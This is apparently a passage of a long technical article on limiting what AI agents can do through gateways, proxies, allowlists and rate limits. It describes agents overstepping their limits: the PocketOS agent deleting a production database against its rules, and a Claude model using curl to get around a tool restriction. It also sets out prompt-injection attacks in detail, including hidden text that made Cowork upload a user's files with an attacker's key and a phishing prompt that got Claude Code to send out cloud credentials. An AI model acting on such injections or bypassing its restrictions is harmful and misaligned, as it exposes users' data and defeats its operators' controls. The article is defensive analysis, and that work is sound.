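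One proposed refinement has the agent estimate how much work the user's request should take and gives it a matching quota of actions. This might catch an agent that starts browsing unrelated sites when its user wanted a summary. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because any quota large enough for a routine coding task would also allow one curl command.

### Controls that work on a single call

Railway's main response was to make volumes deleted over the API recoverable for 48 hours, as on the dashboard, a change that its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a week after the incident. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and will review how it presents token scopes. The 48-hour window would very likely have saved PocketOS most of its trouble, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion.

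However, the delay only applies to deleting a volume, and an agent can destroy the data on it in other ways. An account token can also manage a project's environment variables, where developers often keep database passwords. An agent that finds such a password can connect to the database and delete its tables, which doesn't trigger the delay because the volume stays in place.

A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the agent earlier, because Railway would have refused the deletion. PocketOS could have built a similar restriction itself with credential injection, using a gateway that forwards domain operations and refuses everything else. Like the rate-limit proposal, this puts the control in a gateway, but the gateway checks what each request does before counting requests.

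Approval by a person could also have prevented the deletion. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone. His first example, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent that can find a volume's ID can probably find its name too. His other examples, confirmation by text message or email, are better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

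Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived access to a fixed set of tools. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can only hold for calls made through the server. PocketOS's agent had a shell and a token from a file, so it could have bypassed the MCP server just as it bypassed the dashboard.

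## The Claude Cowork file upload: an injected call to an approved domain

The PocketOS agent sent its destructive request by mistake. In January 2026, outside researchers used prompt injection to make another agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, send a direct API call that leaked its user's files. The call passed through an egress proxy, but the proxy checked only the destination, which was Anthropic's own API.

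In *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, Nolan (2026) describes Cowork as a general-purpose agent that can read, analyse and create files on a user's computer. Anthropic built it for office workers rather than programmers. The user picks a folder to share, and Cowork runs its shell commands in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, code in the VM can reach the shared folder and a folder of Claude's own settings, but nothing else on the user's disk. The user's credentials stay outside the VM. A proxy lets traffic out only to domains on an allowlist, which included api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without it.

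### From a hidden instruction to the attacker's account

Anthropic credits the discovery to an unnamed third party. Its description matches *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security company PromptArmor published two days after Cowork's launch. Willison (2026) summarised that disclosure on his blog on 14 January, in a post with the same title. His post *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) connects the disclosure to Anthropic's account.

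PromptArmor staged the attack itself, and neither company reports a real theft by this route. In the demonstration, the victim shares a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates with Cowork, then uploads a Word document of the kind people pass around on forums. The document looks like a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular task, but it also contains 1-point white text on a white background. When the victim asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, Claude reads the hidden text as well. The hidden text contains instructions to find the largest file available and upload it with curl to Anthropic's Files API, using the attacker's API key. Claude runs the command, and Cowork doesn't ask the victim to approve it.

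The Files API stores documents so that later requests to a model can refer to them. Anthropic's *Files API* explains that a file belongs to the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, of the key that uploaded it. The loan estimate therefore went to the attacker's account. Anthropic's current documentation says that customers can't download files they have uploaded, but this hardly protects the victim, because the attacker can ask Claude what the file contains. The loan estimate in PromptArmor's example contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

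The attack worked on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a malicious integration guide caused Claude Opus 4.5, a more resistant model, to upload customer records in the same way.

Anthropic had known about the route for months. Security researcher Johann Rehberger found it in the code-running feature of Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude often refused his instructions, especially when they contained a readable API key, until he padded them with harmless code. He reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later it said this had been an error. Rehberger had suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic eventually made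 a similar fix in Cowork.

After PromptArmor's disclosure, Anthropic said it was updating Cowork's VM (TechNadu, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported the same kind of upload from claude.ai, where Anthropic was still working on a fix. Claude.ai runs its code on Anthropic's servers, so a fix to Cowork's VM wouldn't protect it.

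### Whose limit counted the upload

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the API limits each customer organisation's requests using a token bucket, and the Files API currently allows about 500 requests a minute. But the server identifies the organisation by its API key. The upload carried the attacker's key, so it counted towards the attacker's limit. However many files Claude uploaded with that key, none would count towards the victim's limit.

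A limit of zero would have saved PocketOS's database, but a victim whose account allowed no uploads would still have lost the loan estimate. A spending cap fails for the same reason, since Anthropic applies its monthly caps to organisations too. Uploads are also free, so they wouldn't count towards a cap.

In LangChain's case, the script avoided the counter. Here the request reached a working counter, but under somebody else's name.

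A proxy could instead count every request that leaves the VM for api.anthropic.com, whatever key it carries. This would count the upload but offer little protection. Suppose the shared folder holds 10,000 files of 1 MB each. Anthropic now accepts files up to 500 MB, so a script could pack the folder into 20 archives, and a bucket with B = 20 would let them all through at once. When Rehberger tested the route, the maximum was 30 MB, so the script would have needed 334 uploads, which would take just over 31 minutes at r = 10 a minute. PromptArmor's attacker needed only one upload, because the injection targeted one file.

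Capping the volume of outbound data would do more to protect a large folder, though a short, valuable document would still get out. A tight cap would also have interrupted legitimate work in Cowork's original design. The agent's loop ran inside the VM, so ordinary requests to the model carried the contents of the user's files to the same domain.

### Every function behind a domain

After the disclosure, Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capabilities, since allowing a domain allows every function available through it. It had previously thought of the entries as places Claude could safely contact. Anthropic had allowed api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could use the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

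Allowing a domain for one purpose can give an agent much broader access. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* covers versions of its desktop app that use a model hosted by another cloud provider. By default, these versions add api.anthropic.com to the agent's allowlist so that the sandbox can send usage statistics. A filter that checks only the domain would also let through a loan estimate sent to that address.

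Rehberger thought that other domains on claude.ai's allowlist, which is similar to Cowork's, might also allow data theft, though he didn't demonstrate it. Pluto Security, a security vendor that examined Cowork's internals, found that the allowlist on business plans included GitHub and two public package registries. GitHub is a plausible candidate because anyone can open an account and store files there, so an injection could supply a GitHub token instead of an Anthropic key. To prevent this, the proxy would have to distinguish downloading code from uploading it. Blocking all POST requests, the usual kind for sending data, would also block downloads made with git, which use them too.

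Of the three steps that protect the shop's customer database, only credential injection could have helped here, and only if the proxy replaced whatever key the request carried. The file would then have gone to the victim's own account. If the proxy had added a key only to requests without one, the attacker's key would have gone through unchanged. Making the proxy the only way out doesn't stop a request that the proxy approves. Having the API refuse the shop's key unless the call comes from the gateway protects only that key, and the attacker used a different one.

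### The session token

Anthropic fixed the problem by adding another proxy, this one inside the VM, to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. Each VM has a token for its own session, and the proxy forwards only requests that carry this token. It rejects a request with the attacker's key even though the key is valid and the domain is approved.

The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere for the agent. The VM's network controls wouldn't apply to such a fetch because it would come from Anthropic's servers.

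A malicious script might still find the session token and use it. But the token belongs to the victim's session, so an upload made with it wouldn't put the file in the attacker's account. Anthropic also limits what the token can do and can revoke it without cancelling the user's other credentials.

Anthropic put the new proxy inside the VM to establish each request's provenance, meaning where it came from and on whose behalf. If the attacker uploaded his own document from his laptop, the request reaching Anthropic's servers would look just like the one Claude sent from the victim's VM, because both are well-formed uploads with the attacker's valid key. The network addresses would differ, but customers can call the API from many places, so an unfamiliar address proves little. A proxy inside the VM avoids this ambiguity because any request that starts there comes from the Cowork session.

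Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of a foolproof way to identify the source of every request is therefore stricter than it may seem. An API key identifies the account a request will act on, but not the program that sent it or the person whose data it contains. The session token links the two. Like simedw's per-run tokens, it could also give each session its own rate limit.

### The cost of checking near the agent

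A hijacked agent can't alter limits enforced on Anthropic's servers, but those servers lacked the information needed to refuse the upload. A check inside the VM has that information but is easier to tamper with, which is why the usual advice is to enforce limits far from the agent.

Anthropic says that two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside its operating system and would keep working if the agent gained root (full administrator rights) inside the VM. The other four depend on that operating system. Code with root could presumably disable or bypass the new proxy. If the outer controls still checked only the destination, the original upload would then work again.

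In Cowork's original design, Claude ran as an ordinary user without administrator rights, so an attacker should need an additional flaw to get root. But Pluto Security found that the background program that manages the agent runs as root, and that Anthropic had relaxed some conventional protections inside the VM because it treats the VM itself as the main security boundary.

Anthropic's argument from provenance rules out running the check on its servers, but not on the user's computer just outside the VM. A proxy there could also tell that traffic came from Cowork, and code inside the VM couldn't alter the proxy without first escaping. Anthropic doesn't explain why it put the check inside the VM.

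Another option is for the company's network proxy to label requests and for the API provider to enforce the restriction. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes such a feature for business customers. The proxy adds a header to each request listing the organisations the company's staff may use, and Anthropic's servers refuse the request if the API key belongs to an organisation that isn't on the list. This should stop an upload to an attacker's separate organisation. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a similar header that restricts which ChatGPT workspaces a user can log in to.

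As with credential injection, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It must also overwrite any header of that name already in the request, or a malicious script could supply its own list that includes the attacker's organisation. Anthropic tells customers to configure the proxy this way. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, the documentation for the government version, states that the restriction applies only to traffic that passes through the customer's proxy. Cowork's sandbox follows the computer's proxy settings, at least in the versions that use another cloud provider's models.

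| Place for the check | What it can tell about a request's origin | Could code with root in the VM alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy inside the VM | Which session sent it | Probably |
| Proxy on the user's computer, outside the VM | Which VM sent it | Only by escaping the VM |
| The company's network proxy | That it came from the company's network | No |
| Anthropic's servers | Which organisation owns the key, and anything a nearer proxy has added | No |

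The header is coarser than a session token. It would allow an upload made with a malicious colleague's key, because the colleague belongs to an approved organisation. It also doesn't protect people on individual plans, who are among the everyday users PromptArmor was worried about, because those plans don't include the feature.

A check inside the VM also covers less of the agent's activity. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop out of the VM because Cowork became unusable when the VM failed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, web fetches and reads of shared files now run directly on the user's computer, under a separate permission system. Pluto Security reports that Cowork's web search bypasses the network egress controls. The proxy in the VM can vet a curl command, but each of these other routes needs its own check.

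The proxy is also hard for a company to supervise, because endpoint security software can't inspect the VM and Cowork's activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's audit logs. Anthropic observes that the established isolation tools in its products held up, while the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. The fix adds another new, custom-built proxy, so it deserves the same suspicion.

### The phishing exercise

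The Cowork attacker hid the instructions from the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher instead got the user to give them to the agent. The researcher emailed a colleague asking for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like a routine list of setup steps, but it included an instruction to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools store access keys, encode its contents and send them to an outside address.

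The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. Every run used the same prompt, so the results show how reliably that attack worked, not how often other attacks would succeed.

Anthropic says its model-level defences rely on what the user wants. Here the user had typed the instructions, so a classifier checking for conflicts with the user's wishes would have found none. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same steps would have followed them too. Asking for approval probably wouldn't have helped much, since the employee had already agreed to run the prompt and Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests.

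Anthropic concludes that only controls on the agent's environment work in this situation. An egress rule can block the outgoing request regardless of why the agent sends it, and a file boundary can stop the agent from reading the keys. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access by default but allows file reads, so the file boundary has to be set up separately. Anthropic doesn't say whether the sandbox was on during the exercise.

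As in the PocketOS deletion, one request was enough, so a rate limit would not have stopped the upload. Once the attacker has the keys, they can call Amazon from their own computer, and a gateway in front of the agent won't receive those calls.

The egress rule would have worked because the prompt named an outside address that an allowlist could exclude. If the researcher had used Anthropic's Files API with his own key, a filter that checked only domains would have let the credentials through, as it did the loan estimate. The file boundary would still have protected the credentials, since a setup task doesn't need the file that holds them. It couldn't have protected the Cowork user's loan estimate, because that was one of the files the user had asked Claude to read.

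## An experiment comparing instructions with a proxy

PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, but an operator can't estimate from a single incident how often that will happen. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, counted how often three models chose forbidden tools, first with a written rule and then behind a proxy that hid those tools. The preprint studies tool permissions and doesn't test rate limits, but its proxy sits where a gateway's rate limiter would, and forbidding a tool amounts to setting its rate limit to zero.

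### The tools and the tasks

Uppala, an independent researcher, assembled descriptions, in MCP format, of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool had a label for its domain, such as payments, analytics or identity, and each simulated agent had permission to use tools from only one domain. Uppala then wrote 200 requests meant to get an agent to use a tool from another domain, 50 in each of four categories.

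A direct request names the forbidden operation, as when a user asks a customer-records agent to update a client's details and charge the client's card. An indirect request only implies it. For example, an analytics agent gets a message saying that an audit found users who shouldn't have access and ordering the agent to revoke it. In role escalation, the user claims special authority, perhaps as the chief financial officer. Multi-step deception begins with permitted work, such as merging a code fix, and adds a forbidden step, such as charging an account to test the fix.

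All 200 requests come directly from the user, and none are hidden in a web page or document. Uppala calls the first category "direct injection", but an honest employee might well ask for a client's card to be charged. The experiment therefore tests whether models respect access rules under pressure, which is related to but different from resisting an indirect injection.

Each model handled every request under three conditions. In the first, it received no guidance and a combined total of 71 to 182 tools from the permitted and forbidden domains. In the second, it received the same tools, but the system prompt listed the permitted ones and prohibited all others, however the user framed the task. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before passing it to the model.

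The unauthorised invocation rate is the fraction of tasks in which the model selected a tool from the forbidden domain.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In Uppala's experiment, models that were told not to use certain tools still selected them in 4 to 37% of cases. The abstract gives this range as 48 to 68%, but those figures come from the condition with no guidance, so they mostly measure how tempting the tasks made the tools.

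The allowlist helped Llama far more than Qwen. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.8 to 7.7% for Llama and 30.5 to 43.9% for Qwen, do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. On indirect requests, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 52% of tasks without the allowlist and 58% with it. The difference is three tasks out of 50, too few to show that the allowlist made Qwen worse, but it clearly didn't help. Haiku did worst on role escalation, where it chose a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks with no guidance and still 22% with the allowlist.

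Uppala concludes that a model's general capability doesn't predict whether it will obey instructions. Three models are weak evidence for that, but they do show that a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

### Two checks in the proxy

The proxy first checks the agent's role when the agent requests the list of tools. The request includes a signed token containing that role. The proxy verifies the signature, looks up the domains the role may use, and returns only the tools labeled with those domains. An analytics agent never receives a description of Stripe's refund tool, so the model can't pick it from the list.

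When the agent calls a tool, the proxy compares the tool's label with the agent's role a second time before forwarding the call. Hiding tools from the list makes the model less likely to try them, but injected text can supply a hidden tool's name, and without the second check anyone who knew the name could use the tool. An operator could also add a token bucket at this second check.

The proxy took a median of 1.5 ms to process a request for the tool list, measured over 1,000 requests on one machine. A database lookup took up nearly all of that time. One request in a hundred took more than 4.4 ms, which is still far less than the half a second or more that a language model typically takes to reply. Uppala gives no separate timing for the second check. He also didn't test the proxy over a real network or under heavy load, where a shared counter might add more delay than a lookup does.

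The design assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the tokens or planted malicious descriptions in the tool registry. Uppala also warns that an agent could delegate work to a second agent with broader permissions. The proxy checks a tool's domain but not what the call would do, so an attacker who hijacks a payments agent can still use it to refund money to themselves.

### Results on ordinary tasks

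A proxy that blocked everything would also score 0%, so Uppala ran 140 harmless requests that the agents had permission to carry out. This time the models could choose not to call a tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

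These are the shares of requests that each model handled exactly as intended. The proxy refused no permitted calls, so Qwen's drop of 12 percentage points must come from the model's own behavior. Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools were visible. Qwen may have become more likely to make no tool call when it saw fewer tools. On another 100 requests, which the permitted tools couldn't satisfy, it made no tool call 35% of the time with the allowlist and 86% of the time behind the proxy. Declining was sensible for those requests, but it would lower Qwen's score on requests the permitted tools could satisfy.

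Haiku's scores are low in every column, and Uppala doesn't explain why. On the 100 unsatisfiable requests, Haiku made no tool call 99% of the time, both with the allowlist and behind the proxy. This casts doubt on its results in the main experiment, where Uppala forced every model to choose a tool. That kept an analytics agent from declining a request to revoke someone's access, as it normally should. The two sets of requests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Haiku's 11.5% probably overstates how often it would break the rule in normal use.

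### An agent with another route

The proxy's 0% follows from its design, since a model can't select something that isn't on its list. Running the 200 tasks confirmed that the filter worked but could show little else. The evidence against written rules is more informative, though it comes from one prompt template, two small open models and one lightweight commercial model.

None of these agents had a shell. If an analytics agent had a shell and a Stripe key, it could run a script that requested the refund from Stripe directly, just as a script could bypass LangChain's counters. The unauthorised invocation rate would still be 0%, because the model would have selected the shell, which is a permitted tool.

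Much stronger models do sometimes look for such routes. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, includes two examples that the company found by monitoring internal use. A near-final version used curl to open a website that its web-fetching tool couldn't reach, although its instructions clearly prohibited fetching web addresses from the command line. Its reasoning included an argument that this rule didn't apply. An earlier version tried to run web searches from inside a sandbox by exploiting a weakness in the network controls, but the request failed because that sandbox didn't have the weakness.

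Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the replies it monitored. The two cases are anecdotes and involved no attacker, but they cover what Uppala's experiment left out. The written rule didn't stop a direct request, but the network restriction did.

### Injection success rates in newer models

The best figures for actual prompt injection come from tests in which attackers plant instructions in content the agent reads. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the attacker about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The older Opus 4.5 did far worse on a Gray Swan benchmark, where strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% after 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5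 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Anthropic has since retired the benchmark it used for Opus 4.7 because its models had nearly perfect scores. The replacement has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Gray Swan built it with AI companies and British and American government institutes, following the public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026).

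| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The figures can't be compared with those for Opus 4.7, which come from different attacks, or with Uppala's, which measure something else.

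Progress has continued since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested, which is a concern when the attacker's text arrives through the user, as it did in Anthropic's phishing exercise. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, the successor to the Haiku model that Uppala tested, largely matches Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests.

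The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

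P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 100, P is 9.5%. The measured figure for Opus 4.7 is lower, at 5 to 6%. Such a gap is expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, because repeated attempts on a hard scenario add little to the chance of success.

Anthropic's coding test on Opus 5 shows this unevenness. An automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. If every attempt had had the same chance, we would expect at least one success in about 27 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 13, where its average success rate was about 1.7%, three times the overall rate. Adding Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect content before the model acts on it, cut the number of scenarios with a successful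 attack to four.

An operator runs one system and usually doesn't know whether it is one of the resistant ones. A low average attack success rate across systems is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Suppose an attacker sends the shop's support agent 1,000 tickets, each containing a different injection with a 0.1% chance of working. On average, one injection will work, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

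Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the target and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker can try many victims once each. If 10,000 agents with the same 0.1% failure rate read one poisoned web page, it will hijack ten of them on average, and each operator will have seen only one attempt.

A limit on the orders API doesn't reduce the number of injection attempts, because the gateway counts the agent's API calls and injections arrive in the text it reads. If the model ignores an injection, it may make no unusual API call for the gateway to count. To slow the attempts, the shop would have to cap the number of tickets each customer can file. At five a day, one account would need 200 days to file 1,000 tickets, but an attacker with twenty accounts would need only ten days.

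The gateway helps only after an injection succeeds. The shop's daily quota and page-size limit cap the first day's theft at 15,000 customer records, however many tickets the attacker needed. But if the gateway allows even one call like the PocketOS deletion, every attempt carries a small chance of losing everything, so the total risk grows with the number of attempts.

### The missing experiment

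No published study seems to have measured rate limits under prompt injection. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, comes fairly close because it tests a control on tool calls. Its policy gate blocks calls that match certain rules, such as attempts to read a cryptocurrency wallet's credentials, or sends them for review. With the gate on, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. In a separate run of ordinary tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

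Those are good results, but the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the risks in their own test environment and then reran their existing attacks. An attacker who knew the rules might do better. Because the gate checks what a call does, the results also don't show how much capping the number of calls would have helped.

An experiment on rate limits would need an agent with a shell, a working API key and a database to steal from. Researchers could plant the same injections with the cap first in the agent's program and then in a gateway, and count the records stolen in each case. They can already calculate the most requests a correctly enforced token bucket will admit. They don't know how often a hijacked agent, stopped by a counter in its own program, would write a script to get around it, or how many legitimate tasks would fail under a gateway limit low enough to curb the theft.

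## Amazon's AgentCore gateway: how its rate limits work and fail

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway much like the one the shop needs. The gateway is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents, and forwards agents' requests to tools, language models, web APIs and other agents. AWS added rate limits to it in August 2026. In *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), AWS wrote that companies need "a ceiling that holds regardless of how an agent behaves" and offered the new limits as that ceiling.

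AWS's more cautious technical documentation, *Add rate limits to a gateway*, states that the gateway lets a request through when it can't check the request against a limit, and that customers shouldn't rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary. So a limit can fail to stop a request even when the agent can't avoid or alter the limit.

### What the gateway counts

The gateway can limit requests, tokens and connections. Each request counts once, whether it finishes in 50 milliseconds or streams data for 90 seconds. Token limits apply only to calls to language models and count both the text sent to the model and its reply. A connection limit caps how many requests can be in progress at once. AWS measures it in "connections per second", a confusing name because a reply that takes 100 seconds to stream occupies one slot the whole time.

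Each measure catches heavy use that the others miss. A retry loop sends many requests, a hard reasoning task uses many tokens, and a long research session can hold a connection open with little traffic. A customer can set limits on all three, and the gateway then refuses any request that exceeds one of them.

According to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*, request limits can be set per second or per minute, and token limits only per minute. The shop therefore can't use this feature to enforce its quota of 300 lookups a day. Even a limit of one request a minute, which is too slow for a busy support agent, allows 1,440 requests a day. At 50 records a page, that is enough to copy 72,000 of the shop's 90,000 customer records.

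The rate limiter also ignores page size. To restrict page size, the shop would need a separate feature, which AWS released in March and describes in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The feature checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. In AWS's example, a rule lets an agent called refund-agent process only refunds below $500. The shop could write a similar rule that allows a record search only if it requests 50 records or fewer.

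AWS describes the gateway as the natural place for limits because every call passes through it, which is true only if the agent can't reach the tools another way. The shop would still have to take the three steps that make a gateway unavoidable.

### How requests are sorted into buckets

The customer chooses one to ten dimension keys for each rate limit. These are the properties the gateway uses to sort requests into buckets, and they can include the name of the tool, the model or the target (the service behind the gateway), as well as the caller's identity. The gateway gets the identity from either Amazon's access-control system or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement about the caller whose fields are called claims.

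The customer then writes entries, which set the allowed rate for particular values of those keys. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* gives an example with five targets. One entry allows a busy booking service 100 requests a second. Another has an asterisk in place of a name and allows 10. The booking service matches both entries, but the gateway applies the one that names it. The asterisk gives each of the other four targets its own bucket, so the five together can receive 140 requests a second.

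An asterisk can appear only at the end of the list of values. If the keys are the caller's role, the model and the user, in that order, an entry can cover every user in one role for one model, but not every role for one model, because the asterisk for the role would come before the model's name. To restrict a model for everybody, the customer has to write an entry for each role or create another limit that uses the model as its only key.

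Without an asterisk entry, a limit applies only to callers who match one of its other entries. AWS gives the example of a limit whose only entry allows a user named Arnav 100 requests a minute. When John calls the gateway, no entry matches him, so the gateway skips the limit and he can send as many requests as AWS's general quotas for the account allow. AWS recommends always adding an asterisk entry as a catch-all, such as 50 requests a minute for anyone not named.

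### Five busy users and a sixth

A request must pass every rate limit that applies to it. In AWS's example, a company limits its Basic users to 100 requests a minute as a group and 20 each. Without the individual limit, one person could use all 100.

With both limits in place, Arnav's twenty-first request in a minute fails even if nobody else in the group has sent any. But if five of his colleagues each use their full 20, the group's allowance is gone and Arnav's first request fails. The individual limit caps how much of the group's allowance one person can use but doesn't reserve a share for anyone.

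The individual limit works well against a hijacked agent acting as one Basic user, which can take at most a fifth of the group's capacity, however fast its script runs. The gateway checks limits with more keys first and stops at the first refusal, so requests that exceed the individual limit never reach the group check. An attacker who hijacks five users' agents can still lock out everyone else. The company could prevent this by raising the group limit to 20 times the number of users, but with 50 users the group could then send 1,000 requests a minute to the services behind the gateway.

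### Estimates, corrections and bursts

The gateway estimates the number of input tokens in a call and deducts that estimate from the bucket before forwarding the call. The length of the reply isn't known until it arrives, so the gateway corrects the deduction then, using the model provider's count of input and output tokens.

In AWS's example configuration, a Basic user gets 20,000 tokens a minute on an ordinary model. If a script sends ten 1,500-token prompts at once and each reply runs to 8,000 tokens, the gateway initially deducts only the 15,000 prompt tokens, so all ten calls pass. When the replies finish, the user has used 95,000 tokens, almost five times the limit. AWS acknowledges that usage can temporarily exceed the configured rate. A connection limit would reduce the overshoot, because a user limited to two calls at a time could have only two uncounted replies in progress.

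Kamino (2026), in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, tested the feature a week after its release and found that request limits can be exceeded too. With a limit of two requests a minute, 14 calls in a row went through after a quiet period. Kamino attributes this to unused permits that had built up in a token bucket. If the 14 calls took less than a minute, at most two permits arrived during the burst, so the bucket must have held at least 12 permits, or six minutes' worth, when it began.

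In another run with the same limit, the gateway refused the seventh call. The bucket may have been less full that time. The gateway may also run on several servers whose counts sometimes differ, which would produce irregular bursts like these. Two informal runs aren't enough to determine the cause.

AWS's example entries set a rate and a period but no bucket size, so the customer can calculate the long-run average but not the size of the first burst. If a limit of one deletion a minute also allowed six minutes' worth at once, the agent trying to delete forty volumes would delete six before the gateway refused a request.

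Kamino's token test is harder to interpret. Under a limit of 300 tokens a minute, three calls of about 210 tokens each succeeded and the fourth failed. The gateway's reply gave a wait of 0.2 seconds, the time it takes to add one token at that rate. If the bucket had started with 300 tokens and the gateway had deducted the full excess, the wait would have been about a minute. So either the bucket started with more than a minute's allowance, or the correction doesn't deduct all of the excess. Kamino advises anyone who can't tolerate overshoot, for example in billing, to add a check in the service behind the gateway.

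### Whose identity the gateway counts

To carry out a user's request, an agent may make several further calls through the gateway. The gateway can count these calls as the user's or the agent's, depending on the token the agent presents.

In an on-behalf-of exchange, the agent trades the user's token for one that still carries the user's identity. The gateway then counts the agent's calls against the user's limits, which can use up an allowance quickly. If Arnav's question takes one request to start the agent, six document searches and seven calls to a model, it uses 14 of his 20 requests. A second question in the same minute would fail partway through. A company that sets limits for human typing speeds will have to raise them when agents start working for its users.

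The agent can instead obtain its own token through a machine-to-machine grant. Its calls then carry the agent's identity, so Arnav's limits don't apply to them. AWS recommends adding a limit for the agent itself, using a token claim that identifies it, such as azp ("authorized party"). If the company doesn't add one and has no catch-all entry that covers the agent, only AWS's account quotas limit the agent's calls.

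The choice affects what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent. Suppose the agent serves 200 people and has its own limit of 600 requests a minute. One poisoned document could make it use all 600 and shut out the other 199 users. With exchanged tokens, the same document could use up only the limit of the user who opened it, which is 20 requests a minute. But if all 200 people open the document, their limits add up to 4,000 requests a minute, so the company also needs the group limit to hold the total to 100.

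The shop's agent may have to use its own token, because a customer who emails a support ticket hasn't logged in and has no token for the agent to exchange. The gateway can cap the agent's total calls, but any limit per ticket has to stay in the agent's program.

The company should also count by a claim that the agent can't easily change. AWS advises against using jti, which is different in every token. A limit based on jti gives each new token a full bucket, so an agent that gets a new token for every call would never reach the limit. The user's ID or role is more stable.

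Identities in ordinary headers are weaker still. AgentCore's runtime, the service that hosts agents, can accept a user's ID in a header, but AWS warns that the runtime doesn't verify the ID and relies on the calling program to supply the right one. A signed token proves who the user is. Unkey, which makes another gateway, lets customers count requests by a header but advises this only when a trusted proxy sets the header. Otherwise a hijacked agent could put a different name in the header of each request and get a new bucket every time.

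### Why a rate of zero is not a dependable ban

AWS suggests blocking particular callers by setting their rate to zero. In its example, only employees in the Beta group may use Claude Fable 5, and everyone else has a rate of zero for that model. The block works under normal conditions. When Kamino set the rate for one model to zero, the gateway refused the first call to it but still accepted calls to another model.

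But a rate limit of zero fails in the same way as any other rate limit. If AWS's rate-limit service goes down, the gateway stops enforcing the limit and forwards the requests. If PocketOS had relied on a zero limit to block deletions, the agent could still have deleted its database during an outage, because the deletion took only one request.

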